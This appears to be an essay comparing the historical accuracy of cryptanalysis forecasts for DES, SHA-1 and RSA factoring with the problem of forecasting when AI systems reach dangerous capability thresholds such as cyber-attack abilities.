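# What the record of cryptanalysis forecasts teaches about predicting dangerous AI capabilities

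## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be scored

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break ciphers, digital signatures and other cryptographic schemes. People who rely on such a scheme need to estimate how long it will remain secure, because medical records, contracts and state papers may have to stay secret for decades. Since the 1970s cryptographers have therefore published estimates of the resources an attack would need, tables of safe key sizes by year, and official dates for retiring an algorithm. Many of those dates have passed, so anyone can compare the predictions with what happened.

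### Ciphers, hash functions and public keys

A secret-key cipher scrambles a message using a key that the sender and receiver share. An attacker can try every possible key until one works, which cryptographers call exhaustive key search. A key of n bits (binary digits) has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1977, uses 56-bit keys, so there are about 72 quadrillion possible keys. The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra noted in *Key Lengths*, a 2004 handbook chapter, that despite long study nobody had found a faster way than exhaustive search to recover a DES key from one message and its encrypted form. The weakness of DES was its short keys. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), has keys of 128 bits or more.

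A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, without using a key. Software uses the output as a fingerprint to check that a file or a signed document has not changed. Two different inputs with the same output form a collision. Someone who can produce collisions on demand may be able to get a harmless document signed and attach the signature to a harmful one. With an output of H bits, a collision turns up after about 1.25 × 2^(H/2) random attempts, far fewer than 2^H, for the same reason that a room of 23 people probably contains two with the same birthday. A hash output must therefore be twice as long as the key of a cipher of similar strength. SHA-256, a widely used hash function with 256-bit outputs, should withstand about 2^128 attempts. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) calculates that the whole Bitcoin network, which computed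 roughly 2^66 hashes a second in 2020, would need tens of billions of years to produce one collision.

Secret-key ciphers don't give two strangers a way to share a key. Public-key cryptography avoids this problem by having each user publish one key and keep a matching key secret. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described the best-known such scheme, RSA, in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* (1978). In RSA, publishing the encryption key does not reveal the decryption key.

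A small example shows how RSA works. Alice picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33 (the modulus), along with the exponent 3. To send her the number 4, Bob computes 4^3 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. Alice raises 31 to the power of her secret exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. She used her primes to find the 7. She computed (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, then chose 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. An eavesdropper who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can repeat that calculation and read every message sent to Alice. Factoring 33 takes a moment, but RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring a product of two 300-digit primes.

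Other public-key schemes rely on discrete logarithms. When successive powers of 3 are divided by 7, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Computing the remainder for a given exponent is quick even when the numbers are enormous. Finding the exponent from the remainder, such as the exponent 3 from the remainder 6, is the discrete logarithm problem. For well-chosen large numbers, it appears to be about as hard as factoring.

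Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. As Lenstra put it, "the only evidence of their difficulty is our failure to solve them". A proof would make much of the forecasting unnecessary.

### Measuring an attack

A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack on it takes about 2^n basic steps. For a sound secret-key cipher, n is the length of the key. For RSA, n is much smaller than the key length, because some factoring methods (the number field sieve is the fastest in general use) are far faster than trying divisors one by one. So a 128-bit AES key is out of reach, while breaking a 128-bit RSA key is, in Smart and Thomé's comparison, an undergraduate project. Lengthening an RSA key also adds less security than one might expect. Lenstra estimated that factoring a 2048-bit modulus would take at least 2 billion times as much effort as factoring a 1024-bit one. Two billion is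 about 2^31, so by that cautious estimate the extra 1,024 bits of key add only about 31 bits of security.

A "basic step" is a loose unit, since testing one DES key and computing one hash take different amounts of work. Reports of actual attacks use more concrete units. Older papers use MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that executes a million instructions per second, or about 3 × 10^13 instructions. Newer papers use core-years, the work one processor core does in a year. A core did much less work in a year in 2003 than in 2020, so a figure in core-years means little unless the processor is named. For instance, the team that factored a 576-bit number in 2003 used about 12 years of computing time on a 1 GHz Pentium III, spread over many machines.

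Money is often the most useful unit because it can be compared with an attacker's budget. Lenstra multiplied the price of the equipment by the number of days it must run and called the result dollar-days. A 1980 estimate that a $50 million machine would find a DES key in two days on average works out to 100 million dollar-days. A machine at half the price would take twice as long, so the product stays the same. An attack can also be priced at cloud-computing rates, at which, according to Smart and Thomé, finding a DES key cost $14,700 in 2012 and $4,500 in 2018, only because Amazon had cut its prices. The figure for AES-128 was about 10^25 dollars.

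That fall in price illustrates one way a scheme loses its protection, which is that computing gets cheaper. Arjen Lenstra assumed that the cost of any fixed attack halves every 18 months, which removes one bit of security from every scheme in that time. A bigger budget has the same effect without any technical progress, and a thousand times more money makes up for about ten bits. Budgets matter when reading the public record because academics have often worked with whatever computing time they could get for free, while a government can pay for more. In the 1980s, for example, Lenstra and Mark Manasse farmed out factoring work by electronic mail.

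Better algorithms are harder to plan for. A new method usually weakens only one family of schemes, but it can suddenly remove many bits of security. Lenstra pointed out that the chip industry treats Moore's law partly as a target and works to meet it, whereas mathematicians have no comparable target for new ideas. He assumed that past rates of progress would continue, and claimed only that this was reasonable.

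Finally, somebody may build a new kind of machine. A large, reliable quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, meaning that the work would grow only as a fixed power of the number's length, so longer RSA keys would offer little protection.

A forecast about key sizes concerns the most security a system could offer if everything else were in order. It does not cover faulty software, badly designed protocols or careless users, which attackers exploit more often than weaknesses in the mathematics.

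### Estimates, forecasts and retirement dates

Writers on cryptography regularly run together three statements which have to be kept apart before anyone can score them.

An effort estimate states how much work an attack would take with a given method on given hardware, but doesn't predict when the attack will succeed. In 1977 Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, told the columnist Martin Gardner that factoring the product of two 63-digit primes would take about 40 quadrillion years. He also offered $100 for decrypting a message under a key of similar size, RSA-129, which was factored in 1994. Cook, in *Looking back at Martin Gardner’s RSA article*, notices a tension between the estimate and the bet, as if Rivest trusted his arithmetic for the algorithms and computers of 1977 but would stake only a small sum on its staying valid. The two views are compatible because the estimate was about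 a particular method, while the prize was a modest bet on the future.

A forecast states that something will or will not be possible by a date, with or without a probability. Lenstra forecast in 2004 that 1024-bit RSA would offer adequate protection until 2006 and 2048-bit RSA until at least 2030. Unlike many forecasters, he defined his standard. Protection was adequate if an attack in the year in question would cost at least about 40 million dollar-days, his figure for the cost of breaking DES in 1982. He chose 1982 because DES was then in wide commercial use and came up for its first official review, so people must have thought it good enough.

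A retirement date is the year after which a standards body no longer allows a key size or an algorithm. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stopped allowing 1024-bit RSA keys for new digital signatures in federal systems after 2013. The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored by then had 768 bits. NIST's date was a policy choice that took into account the likely progress of attackers and the time agencies need to change their equipment, so it was not a failed prediction of a break in 2013. The dates can also move from one document to another without any new view of the attacks. For example, in a draft of its general guidance on managing keys, NIST (2025) removed the time frames for approved algorithms and referred readers to a separate publication, SP 800-131A.

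### Scoring

A forecast's score consists of the size of the error, its direction, and whether the warning left time to replace the scheme. The size is measured in years if the forecast gives a date and in powers of ten if it gives a cost. The direction is whether the break came earlier or later than forecast or, for a cost, whether the attack was cheaper or more expensive.

An error in years is simple to compute if someone made a forecast. In their 1978 paper, Rivest and colleagues estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computation. Smart and Thomé observe that numbers of this size were secure for barely a decade, and RSA-100, a 100-digit challenge number, was factored in April 1991. A reader who took the estimate as a promise of safety until 2078 expected the break at least 87 years too late. That error is in the reader's forecast, since the paper estimated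 computing time and did not predict a date.

DES gives an example of an error in cost. The 1980 figure of 100 million dollar-days, halved every 18 months, falls to about 24,000 dollar-days after 18 years, or twelve halvings. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that by Smart and Thomé's account cost $200,000 and could find a key in 22 hours, or about 180,000 dollar-days. (Lenstra gives a lower price, $130,000, and a running time of days, so the order of magnitude is the same.) The real attack thus cost a little under ten times the projection, which is a small error over a period in which the projected cost fell by a factor of four thousand.

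The warning a forecast gives should be scored separately from the accuracy of its date, because a vague alarm that leaves time to act can be more useful than an accurate date that arrives too late. The hash function MD5 appeared in 1991. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision in one of its components, and cryptographers began to advise against using MD5. A team led by Xiaoyun Wang announced a collision for the full function in 2004. Despite those eight years of notice, MD5 stayed in wide use, and in 2012 the Flame malware exploited it to attack Microsoft's operating systems. The warning was adequate even though the response was not, and a score that counted only years of error would not show this.

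Some forecasts are hard to score. Lenstra's forecast for 2048-bit RSA cannot be scored yet because its date has not arrived. A single outcome cannot show that a probability of 20% was wrong, though the outcomes of many such forecasts can. The public record shows only what people have done and chosen to publish. Lenstra expected factoring a 1024-bit number to become affordable, by his standard of 40 million dollar-days, after 2006, but the public factoring record was still 829 bits in February 2020. This does not refute him, because no academic team could have afforded that much, and an intelligence agency that had spent the money would be unlikely to announce it.

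The consequences of an error depend on its direction. If a break comes earlier than forecast, an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages can read them, and changing the key afterwards will not make them secret again. Replacing a public-key scheme is also slow because, as Lenstra noted, there are few equivalent schemes to switch to. If the break comes later than forecast, users have adopted protection they did not yet need, and how much this slows them down depends on the scheme. A longer AES key barely affects speed, but longer RSA keys markedly slow both encryption and signing, so RSA users have always wanted the smallest key that would be secure enough.

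Forecasters know about this imbalance and lean to the safe side. Lenstra worked out two dates for 2048-bit RSA, 2030 and 2040, from two assumptions about how fast the computation needed for factoring grows with the size of the number. He called the assumption behind the earlier date the more prudent. If the break comes in 2040, the 2030 date will have been ten years too early as a best guess but sound as a lower limit. Scoring a forecast therefore requires knowing which of these the forecaster meant to give.

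### Capability thresholds in AI

Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar forecasting problem, and they have addressed it mainly with capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), defines a threshold for cybersecurity called Critical. A model reaches it if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every level of severity without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At this level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, not only before release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced after a few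 days of testing that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the threshold. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it concluded that Astra had.

A threshold of this sort specifies what would be dangerous and what must then happen, but not when a model will reach it, so by itself it is not a forecast, just as a key size is not. Thresholds are also harder to check than factorizations, which anyone can verify by multiplying. In Astra's case, 25 days passed between the first public statement of doubt and the finding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The wording of thresholds may also change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August,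 as its models approached or reached thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

Cryptographers have tried several ways of predicting when an attack would become possible, and their results are on record. The question is whether any of these methods could be used to predict a dangerous AI capability early enough for someone to put safeguards in place first.

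## Cost estimates built on a known attack

The most direct way to predict a break is to estimate the cost of the best published attack. A forecaster counts the attack's steps, works out what the hardware to perform them would cost today, and lowers that figure for later years in line with the expected fall in the cost of computing. If an attack takes W steps, each step now costs c dollars, and that cost halves every h years, then after t years the attack should cost W × c / 2^(t/h) dollars. Cryptographers have usually set h at about a year and a half, which means costs fall tenfold every five years. The formula holds W fixed, so it accounts for cheaper computing but not for better attacks.

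### Pricing a search for DES keys

The number of steps needed to break DES was never in much doubt. There are 2^56 keys, and an attacker tries half of them on average. Cryptographers found statistical attacks in the early 1990s, but using one required about 2^47 blocks of text together with their encrypted forms. Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, considered these attacks of only theoretical interest. Exhaustive search remained the practical method, so the errors in DES forecasts come almost entirely from estimates of the hardware.

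Soon after the government released the draft standard in March 1975, Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, began estimating what it would cost to try every key. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) recalled that his first figure was $650 million for a machine that would take a week. He and his colleague Martin Hellman then reduced the estimate to $20 million for a machine that would take a day. Their design had a million identical chips, each testing one key per microsecond, so it would run through all 72 quadrillion keys in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 on average. At $10 a chip, doubled to cover power supplies and control circuits, the hardware came to $20 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that was about $5,000 per key. They expected computing to become ten times cheaper every five years, so a decade later the machine would cost $200,000 and each key $50.

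The National Bureau of Standards, the predecessor of NIST, invited Diffie to present the design to a workshop of outside engineers and researchers in August 1976. *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) records their objections. One was that existing chips would take 40 microseconds per key, not the one microsecond the design assumed. A participant from Motorola thought that only one manufacturer could supply the fast chips in such numbers, and not for another four or five years. He also expected an order for a million to cost nearer $100 a chip than $10. The participants priced a million-chip machine of their own at $72 million, with completion in 1990 and a 10–20% chance of success. The report's summary turned this estimate into an unqualified statement that a machine able to try every key in about a day would cost several tens of millions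 of dollars and could not run before 1990.

Michael Wiener, an engineer at the Canadian laboratory Bell-Northern Research, thought that such estimates were weakened by incomplete designs and guesses about future technology. In 1993 he published a design for a search chip, specified down to the individual logic gates, that used an already mature manufacturing process. DES scrambles a block of text in 16 rounds. Wiener gave each round its own circuitry, as on an assembly line, so the chip worked on 16 keys at once and finished testing one every clock cycle, or 50 million a second. Each chip cost $10.50. A $1 million machine would hold 57,600 of them and find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Development would add about $500,000. Two years earlier, Gilles Garon and Richard Outerbridge had published estimates that a $1 million machine would need nine days in 1995 and 43 hours in 2000.

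Nobody is publicly known to have built Wiener's machine. The Electronic Frontier Foundation built a smaller one to settle the argument, and described it in EFF's *Overview*, the opening chapter of a book that also printed the full plans. It had about 1,500 custom chips, tested 92 billion keys a second, and needed 4.5 days on average to find a key. The budget was $210,000, including $80,000 for labor. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest to find a DES key after 56 hours, according to Rambus, a chip company that later bought one of the firms involved. The builders were lucky, because the machine could test only about a quarter of the keys in that time.

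Multiplying price by average search time gives the cost of each design in dollar-days.

| Machine | Price | Average search | Dollar-days per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours | 8.3 million |
| Standards workshop, for 1990 | $72 million | 10 hours | 30 million |
| Garon and Outerbridge, for 1995 | $1 million | 9 days | 9 million |
| Wiener's design, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 146,000 |
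| Wiener's update, 1997 | $1 million | 35 minutes | 24,000 |
| EFF's machine, 1998 | $210,000 | 4.5 days | 945,000 |

Falling hardware prices explain the difference between the 1976 and 1993 designs only if the assumed speed of the 1976 chip is corrected. At a tenfold fall every five years, Diffie and Hellman's 8.3 million dollar-days should have shrunk to about 3,300 by 1993. Wiener's figure is 44 times higher, so their forecast was about eight years too early. Nearly all of that gap already existed in 1976. With the chips that manufacturers said they could make then, which would take 40 microseconds to test a key, the same $20 million machine would have needed 333 million dollar-days to find the right one. Seventeen years of falling prices reduce that to 133,000, within 10% of Wiener's figure. The match is partly luck, since the workshop also disputed the $10 chip price, but it suggests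 that the assumed rate of decline was about right and that the assumptions about the chip were too optimistic.

The workshop erred in the other direction, overestimating the cost. Carried back three years to 1990, Wiener's price is about 580,000 dollar-days, a fiftieth of what the participants had expected for that year. Their date is harder to fault, because no public machine existed until 1998. The boldest forecast came from Robert Jueneman, who predicted in 1981 that by 1985 half a million dollars would buy a machine that could find a key every hour. That is about 21,000 dollar-days, less than the price of Wiener's updated design twelve years after Jueneman's date. Wiener's 1993 price, carried back to 1985, is about 280 times Jueneman's figure.

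EFF's machine fits the trend badly. Wiener (1997), in *Efficient DES Key Search An Update*, calculated that newer manufacturing had made his chip six times faster at the same price, cutting the cost to 24,000 dollar-days before design work. EFF paid about 40 times as much per key, or 24 times as much without the labor. Its chips tested 60 million keys a second against 300 million for Wiener's updated chip, a factor of five. With its share of the boards and power supplies, each EFF chip cost about $85 against Wiener's $17, another factor of five. A small buyer gets less for each dollar-day than a large one, because Wiener had assumed orders of at least 10,000 chips and a more advanced process, while EFF bought a small batch of conservatively designed chips.

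The builders' figures also show a larger error in the 1980 estimate, which implied a cost of about 24,000 dollar-days by 1998. The machine's average search time was 4.5 days, so the real cost was about 40 times the projection. Smart and Thomé's search time of 22 hours would make it a little under ten times, but that cannot have been the average, because the machine could test only a tenth of the keys in 22 hours.

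Experts at the time disagreed about how accurate the forecasts had been. Seven months before Wiener's paper appeared, Steven Bellovin (1993), a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, wrote on an internet newsgroup that he didn't think Diffie and Hellman's projection had held up. After EFF's success, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the old predictions of falling cost "dead-on" in *The Current State of DES* (1998), a column in Dr. Dobb's Journal. The predicted prices were off by factors of 40 or more in both directions, so "dead-on" is too generous a description of them, but it is a fair description of Diffie and Hellman's conclusion that 56 bits were too few for a standard meant to last.

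Officials who defended DES also used cost estimates, but for the wrong hardware. In June 1997 William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), told a House committee that 78,000 computers had just taken 96 days to find one DES key, and that a 64-bit key would have taken them 7,000 years. Eight extra bits multiply the work by 256, which turns 96 days into about 67 years, so his figure was about a hundred times too high. A larger error was assuming that an attacker would use ordinary computers. Wiener had calculated in 1993 that $100,000 worth of his chips could search as fast as 14 million workstations. In March 1998, four months before EFF announced its machine, Justice Department official Robert Litt was still citing an attack that took 14,000 Pentium computers four months as proof that police could not break DES.

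### The price of a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function with a 160-bit output, so finding a collision by random trial should take about 2^80 attempts. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu circulated a method that needed only 2^69, as Schneier reported in *SHA-1 Broken*. Nobody could afford to run it at the time. Marc Stevens of CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, later made the attack cheaper, and the main question became when someone would pay to run it.

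Jesse Walker of Intel estimated what a SHA-1 collision would cost, and Schneier published the estimate in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* in 2012. Walker put Stevens's attack at 2^74 processor cycles. A 2012 server could perform about 2^61 cycles in a year, so the attack would take 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. Amazon rented out a server for about four cents an hour, or $350 a year, so the attack would cost roughly $2.77 million. Walker then assumed that rental prices would stay fixed while servers became four times faster every three years. On that assumption, the cost would fall to $700,000 by 2015, $173,000 by 2018 and $43,000 by 2021. He concluded that organized criminals could afford a collision by 2018, and that a university research project could afford one by 2021.

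The price fell faster than Walker had forecast. In October 2015 a team that included Stevens estimated that a collision would cost between $75,000 and $120,000 on rented machines, CIO reported in *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say*. Walker's figure for that year was six to nine times higher, and his schedule did not reach $100,000 until 2019, more than three years too late. He had priced ordinary servers and left out hardware better suited to the job. The 2015 team used graphics cards, which perform many simple calculations at once, and a new technique for running the attack on them, according to Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack*.

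Researchers from CWI and Google published the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017. In *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated*, the Finnish company Methics took the result as confirmation of the estimate of about $100,000, although nobody was charged that amount because sponsors had provided the computing time. Interpolating between Walker's dates gives a price of about $280,000 for early 2017, which was nearly three times too high.

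In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the cost of a collision at $11,000, about a sixth of what Walker's schedule implies for that date. They also carried out a harder and more useful attack, a chosen-prefix collision, which they estimated cost $45,000. The forger picks two different beginnings, such as the names on two certificates, and finds endings that make the hash outputs equal. A news story that Vumetric reposted as *Hash snag* (2020) compared these costs with Walker's forecast of $43,000 by 2021. The near match between $43,000 and $45,000 is a coincidence, because Walker had estimated the cost of only the easier attack.

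Walker's errors were small given how uncertain his starting point was. *Collisions w/SHA-1 ~$100,000 TODAY* (Jovanovic, 2015) cited estimates for Stevens's method from 2^60.3 to 2^65.3 operations. That 32-fold range is wider than the sixteenfold fall in price that Walker expected between 2012 and 2018. Jovanovic also pointed out an important advantage over MD5. A route to a full SHA-1 collision had existed for years, whereas in the 1990s nobody had known how to build one for MD5.

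Walker's schedule also erred in the dangerous direction, since an attacker could have acted sooner than he predicted. Defenders still had enough warning. Browser makers had already planned to stop accepting most SHA-1 certificates after January 1, 2017, a date they chose because the attack was getting cheaper. The first public collision came about seven weeks after that date.

### Rivest's 40 quadrillion years

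In factoring, the same kind of calculation was off by a factor of 10^17. Mathematicians in the 1970s had good reason to think the problem would stay hard. In 1976 the number theorist Richard Guy wrote that he did not expect anyone to routinely factor 80-digit numbers without a special form before the end of the century. But *Factoring* (Schneier, 1995) lists records of 80 digits in 1985 and 90 digits in 1988, which passed Guy's limit more than a decade early.

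Rivest's 1977 estimate was more precise. His figure of 40 quadrillion years to factor a product of two 63-digit primes assumed the best method then known and a computer that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, and take the remainder, in one nanosecond. Such a machine would perform about 1.3 × 10^33 multiplications in that time. Rivest could not remember how he had arrived at the estimate, so Atkins, Graff and colleagues reconstructed it in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, their paper on factoring RSA-129.

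The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably John Pollard's rho method. It generates a sequence of numbers until two of them leave the same remainder when divided by the unknown prime p. Because of the birthday effect, this happens after roughly 2√p rounds. Each round takes two multiplications, for a total of 4√p. A 63-digit prime is less than 10^63, so its square root is less than 3.2 × 10^31, and the method needs at most 1.3 × 10^32 multiplications. At one nanosecond each, they would take 4 quadrillion years. Rivest's figure is ten times that, so he may have used the rho method and added an extra zero by mistake.

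The extra zero hardly matters, because the corrected figure of four quadrillion years is still about 300,000 times the age of the universe and would not have made anyone trust RSA less. The estimate was useless as a forecast because Rivest kept the rho method. Atkins and colleagues calculated that the elliptic curve method, a factoring technique from the 1980s, had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 after 5 × 10^15 multiplications. Rivest's imaginary machine would have done those multiplications in two months, about 240 quadrillion times faster than he had estimated. The slip accounts for one of those 17 powers of ten, and better mathematics accounts for the other 16. His hardware assumption did not prevent the error, although it was so generous that such a machine was still hard to believe in 1994.

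The method that broke RSA-129, the quadratic sieve, works on a different principle. For example, 33 can be factored using the number 7. Its square, 49, leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33, and 16 is also a square, 4². So 33 divides 7² − 4², which equals (7 − 4) × (7 + 4), or 3 × 11. Nobody can guess such a pair of squares for a large number, so the sieve constructs one. It first collects many numbers whose squares leave remainders with almost all small prime factors. It then selects a group of these numbers so that every prime appears an even number of times in the product of their remainders, which makes that product a square.

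About 600 volunteers ran the first step on more than 1,600 machines, mostly at night and on weekends, and sent in partial results called relations. After nearly 220 days they had more than eight million usable relations. A parallel computer then spent 45 hours searching for suitable groups of them. Each group had an even chance of giving only the useless factorization of the number into 1 and itself, and the first three did. The fourth gave the two primes on April 2, 1994. The $100 prize had expired in 1982, but no one remembered this until afterwards. The computation had taken between 4,000 and 6,000 MIPS-years.

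Rivest could have produced a far better estimate within a year. In the 1978 paper on RSA, he and his co-authors used a sieve by Richard Schroeppel, whose running time they gave as

L(n) = exp(√(ln n × ln ln n)),

where n is the number to be factored and ln is the natural logarithm. For a 125-digit number, L(n) is about 3.4 × 10^17 steps. At a nanosecond per step that takes eleven years, down from 40 quadrillion. Atkins and colleagues warned against reading such values literally, because the formula omits a correction that nobody knows how to calculate for numbers of practical size. But no plausible correction would restore the lost quadrillions.

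### When the attack stays the same

The formula works well for numbers of similar size factored with the same algorithm. If factoring one number takes time t, a slightly larger one should take t multiplied by the ratio of their L values, and most of the unknown correction cancels out. Researchers used a 116-digit factorization that had taken 400 MIPS-years to predict that a 120-digit number would take 950, and it took 825. The same calculation from 120 digits to RSA-129 gives 4,200 MIPS-years, near the bottom of the range the team reported. In both cases the forecasters knew which program would be used and had recently run it.

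A cost estimate is reliable when the attack is already known and improves slowly. Exhaustive search of DES keys did not improve, because there is no quicker way to try every key. Forecasts of its price missed by factors of tens or a few hundred, not quadrillions. The attack on SHA-1 gained from better techniques and better-suited hardware after 2012, but Walker's estimate was still within a factor of ten. In 1977, factoring was a young subject with few people working on it, and its best method had been in print for only two years. These were reasons not to extend any estimate over decades.

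Such an estimate is better evidence that a scheme is weak than that it is strong. An attacker never has to spend more than the best known attack costs, so Wiener's design was enough to show that DES was weak, even if somebody had a better method. But Rivest's figure set no lower limit on the effort needed to break RSA. It could reassure users only if nobody found a faster way to factor, and his arithmetic offered no evidence about whether anyone would.

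Atkins and colleagues, who factored RSA-129, kept this distinction in mind when they considered 512-bit RSA keys, which were then in wide use. They estimated that factoring a number of that size with the quadratic sieve would take at least 500,000 MIPS-years, but added that this was an old algorithm and that the number field sieve would probably do better. Four months later, in February 1995, Schneier estimated that the number field sieve would take 30,000 MIPS-years, about a seventeenth as much. By his account, mathematicians had said in 1989 that the newer method would never be practical, and in 1992 that it would be faster only for numbers above 130 to 150 digits, but by 1995 it was faster well below 116 digits. Atkins and colleagues said that an organization with a few million dollars could probably break a 512-bit key within months. They thought it better not to make a firm prediction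 beyond that, given how badly the 1977 estimate had turned out.

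## Extending the line of factoring records

A forecaster who distrusts cost estimates can extrapolate from results instead. Factoring suits this approach because mathematicians have published their largest factorizations for decades. The trend in these records also reflects improvements in mathematics, which Rivest's estimate left out. The extrapolation works as long as the combined progress from mathematics, hardware and budgets continues at its past rate.

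Most of the records since 1991 concern challenge numbers published by RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold RSA. Cook points out in *New RSA number factored* that their names are confusing, because some give the number's length in decimal digits and others in bits. RSA-768 has 768 bits but only 232 digits, so it is smaller than RSA-250, which has 250 digits. The dates below come mainly from *Integer Factoring Records*, a list hosted by the French laboratory LORIA, and from *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks attacks on RSA.

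| Number | Date | Digits | Bits | Method | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | 426 | quadratic sieve | 4,000–6,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | 512 | number field sieve | several thousand times less than RSA-768 |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | 768 | number field sieve | about 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | 795 | number field sieve | about 900 core-years (Xeon) |
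| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | 829 | number field sieve | about 2,700 core-years (2.1 GHz Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | September 2026 | 260 | 862 | number field sieve | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | September 2026 | 270 | 896 | number field sieve | about 30 GPU-years |

Stephen Weis of Anthropic holds the current record. He announced in *RSA-896* (2026) that he had factored the 270-digit number RSA-896 on September 19 with Claude, the company's AI model. In November Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-270, but this did not set a record because RSA-270 has the same number of digits and is one bit shorter.

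### How the two sieves work

Factoring 33 took only one lucky square, 7². For a larger number, the quadratic sieve has to combine several. To factor 1649, whose square root is a little under 41, the sieve squares the next few whole numbers and subtracts 1649 from each result. This gives 32 for 41, 115 for 42 and 200 for 43. Both 32 and 200 are smooth, meaning that all their prime factors are small (here only 2 and 5). Their product is 6,400, or 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1763, which leaves a remainder of 114 when divided by 1649. So 1649 divides 114² − 80², which equals 34 × 194. Neither 34 nor 194 is a multiple of 1649, so each must share a factor with it. The shared factors are 17 and 97, whose product is 1649.

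Sieving finds smooth values without dividing each value by every small prime. In this example, the multiples of 5 occur at 42 and 43 and at every fifth number after each, so at 47 and 48, 52 and 53, and so on. A program marks them by counting in fives, does the same for the other small primes, and keeps the places with enough marks. But the values it tests have about half as many digits as the number being factored, and numbers that long are rarely smooth.

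The number field sieve replaces each of these values with two much smaller ones. In base 11, 1649 is 11³ + 2 × 11² + 6 × 11 + 10, which gives the polynomial x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10. At x = 11, this polynomial equals 1649 and a second polynomial, x − 11, equals zero. For each pair of whole numbers a and b, the program tests whether a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³ and a − 11b are both smooth. With a = −1 and b = 1, they are 5 and −12, which are both smooth, so the pair counts as a relation. Enough relations can again produce two squares whose difference is a multiple of 1649, although building them takes harder algebra.

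*Factorization of a 768-Bit RSA Modulus*, a 2010 conference paper by Kleinjung, Aoki and colleagues, describes each stage of factoring a number the size of a real key. Choosing good polynomials took half a year on 80 processors. Sieving took almost two years on many hundreds of machines, or about 1,500 core-years, and produced 64 billion relations. Each machine could work alone, so groups in several countries shared the job. The team then discarded duplicates and relations containing a prime that appeared nowhere else, which left about 2.5 billion. The next stage, the matrix step, finds suitable groups of relations by solving an enormous system of equations while the machines constantly exchange results. It took nearly four months on clusters in three countries, even though the team had made it easier by collecting twice as many relations as strictly needed. Extracting the square roots and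 the factors then took less than half a day.

### Comparing sizes

For a number n, the work grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln n)^(1/3) × (ln ln n)^(2/3)),

where 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The corresponding formula for the quadratic sieve has the square root of ln n, which grows faster than the cube root, so the number field sieve's advantage increases with the size of the number. For decades the formula rested on unproven assumptions. In November 2026 Google Research published AI-generated papers that proved it without them, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). The proof does not make factoring any faster.

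Like its counterpart for the quadratic sieve, the formula is more useful for comparing two sizes than for predicting a running time. The exponent is about 53.0 for 768 bits and about 60.1 for 1024 bits, and the difference of 7.1 makes a 1024-bit number about 1,200 times harder to factor. Kleinjung and colleagues put the ratio at about a thousand. Between 512 and 768 bits the formula gives a factor of about 6,000, which fits their figure of "several thousands".

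### Early forecasts

In 1990 Rivest made a second forecast, with better mathematics, of the key lengths that attackers with different budgets could break. Schneier reproduced the results in a newsgroup post in February 1995. Rivest's middle case assumed a budget of $25 million, the number field sieve, and technology that improved by 33% a year. Under those assumptions, attackers could break keys of 602 bits in 2005, 631 in 2010 and 677 in 2020. Academic teams, which almost certainly spent far less than $25 million, had reached 663 bits by 2005 and 768 by the end of 2009. The forecast was therefore too low, and anyone who relied on it could have chosen a key that was too short to be safe. Nobody can score his high case, which assumed a budget of $25 billion.

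Schneier considered Rivest's figures much too optimistic about the safety of keys and published his own. For the long range, he assumed that the length of the numbers people can factor doubles every decade. Starting from 1024 bits in 1995, he predicted 2048 bits for 2005, 4096 for 2015 and 8192 for 2025. The public records in 2005, 2015 and 2025 were 663, 768 and 829 bits.

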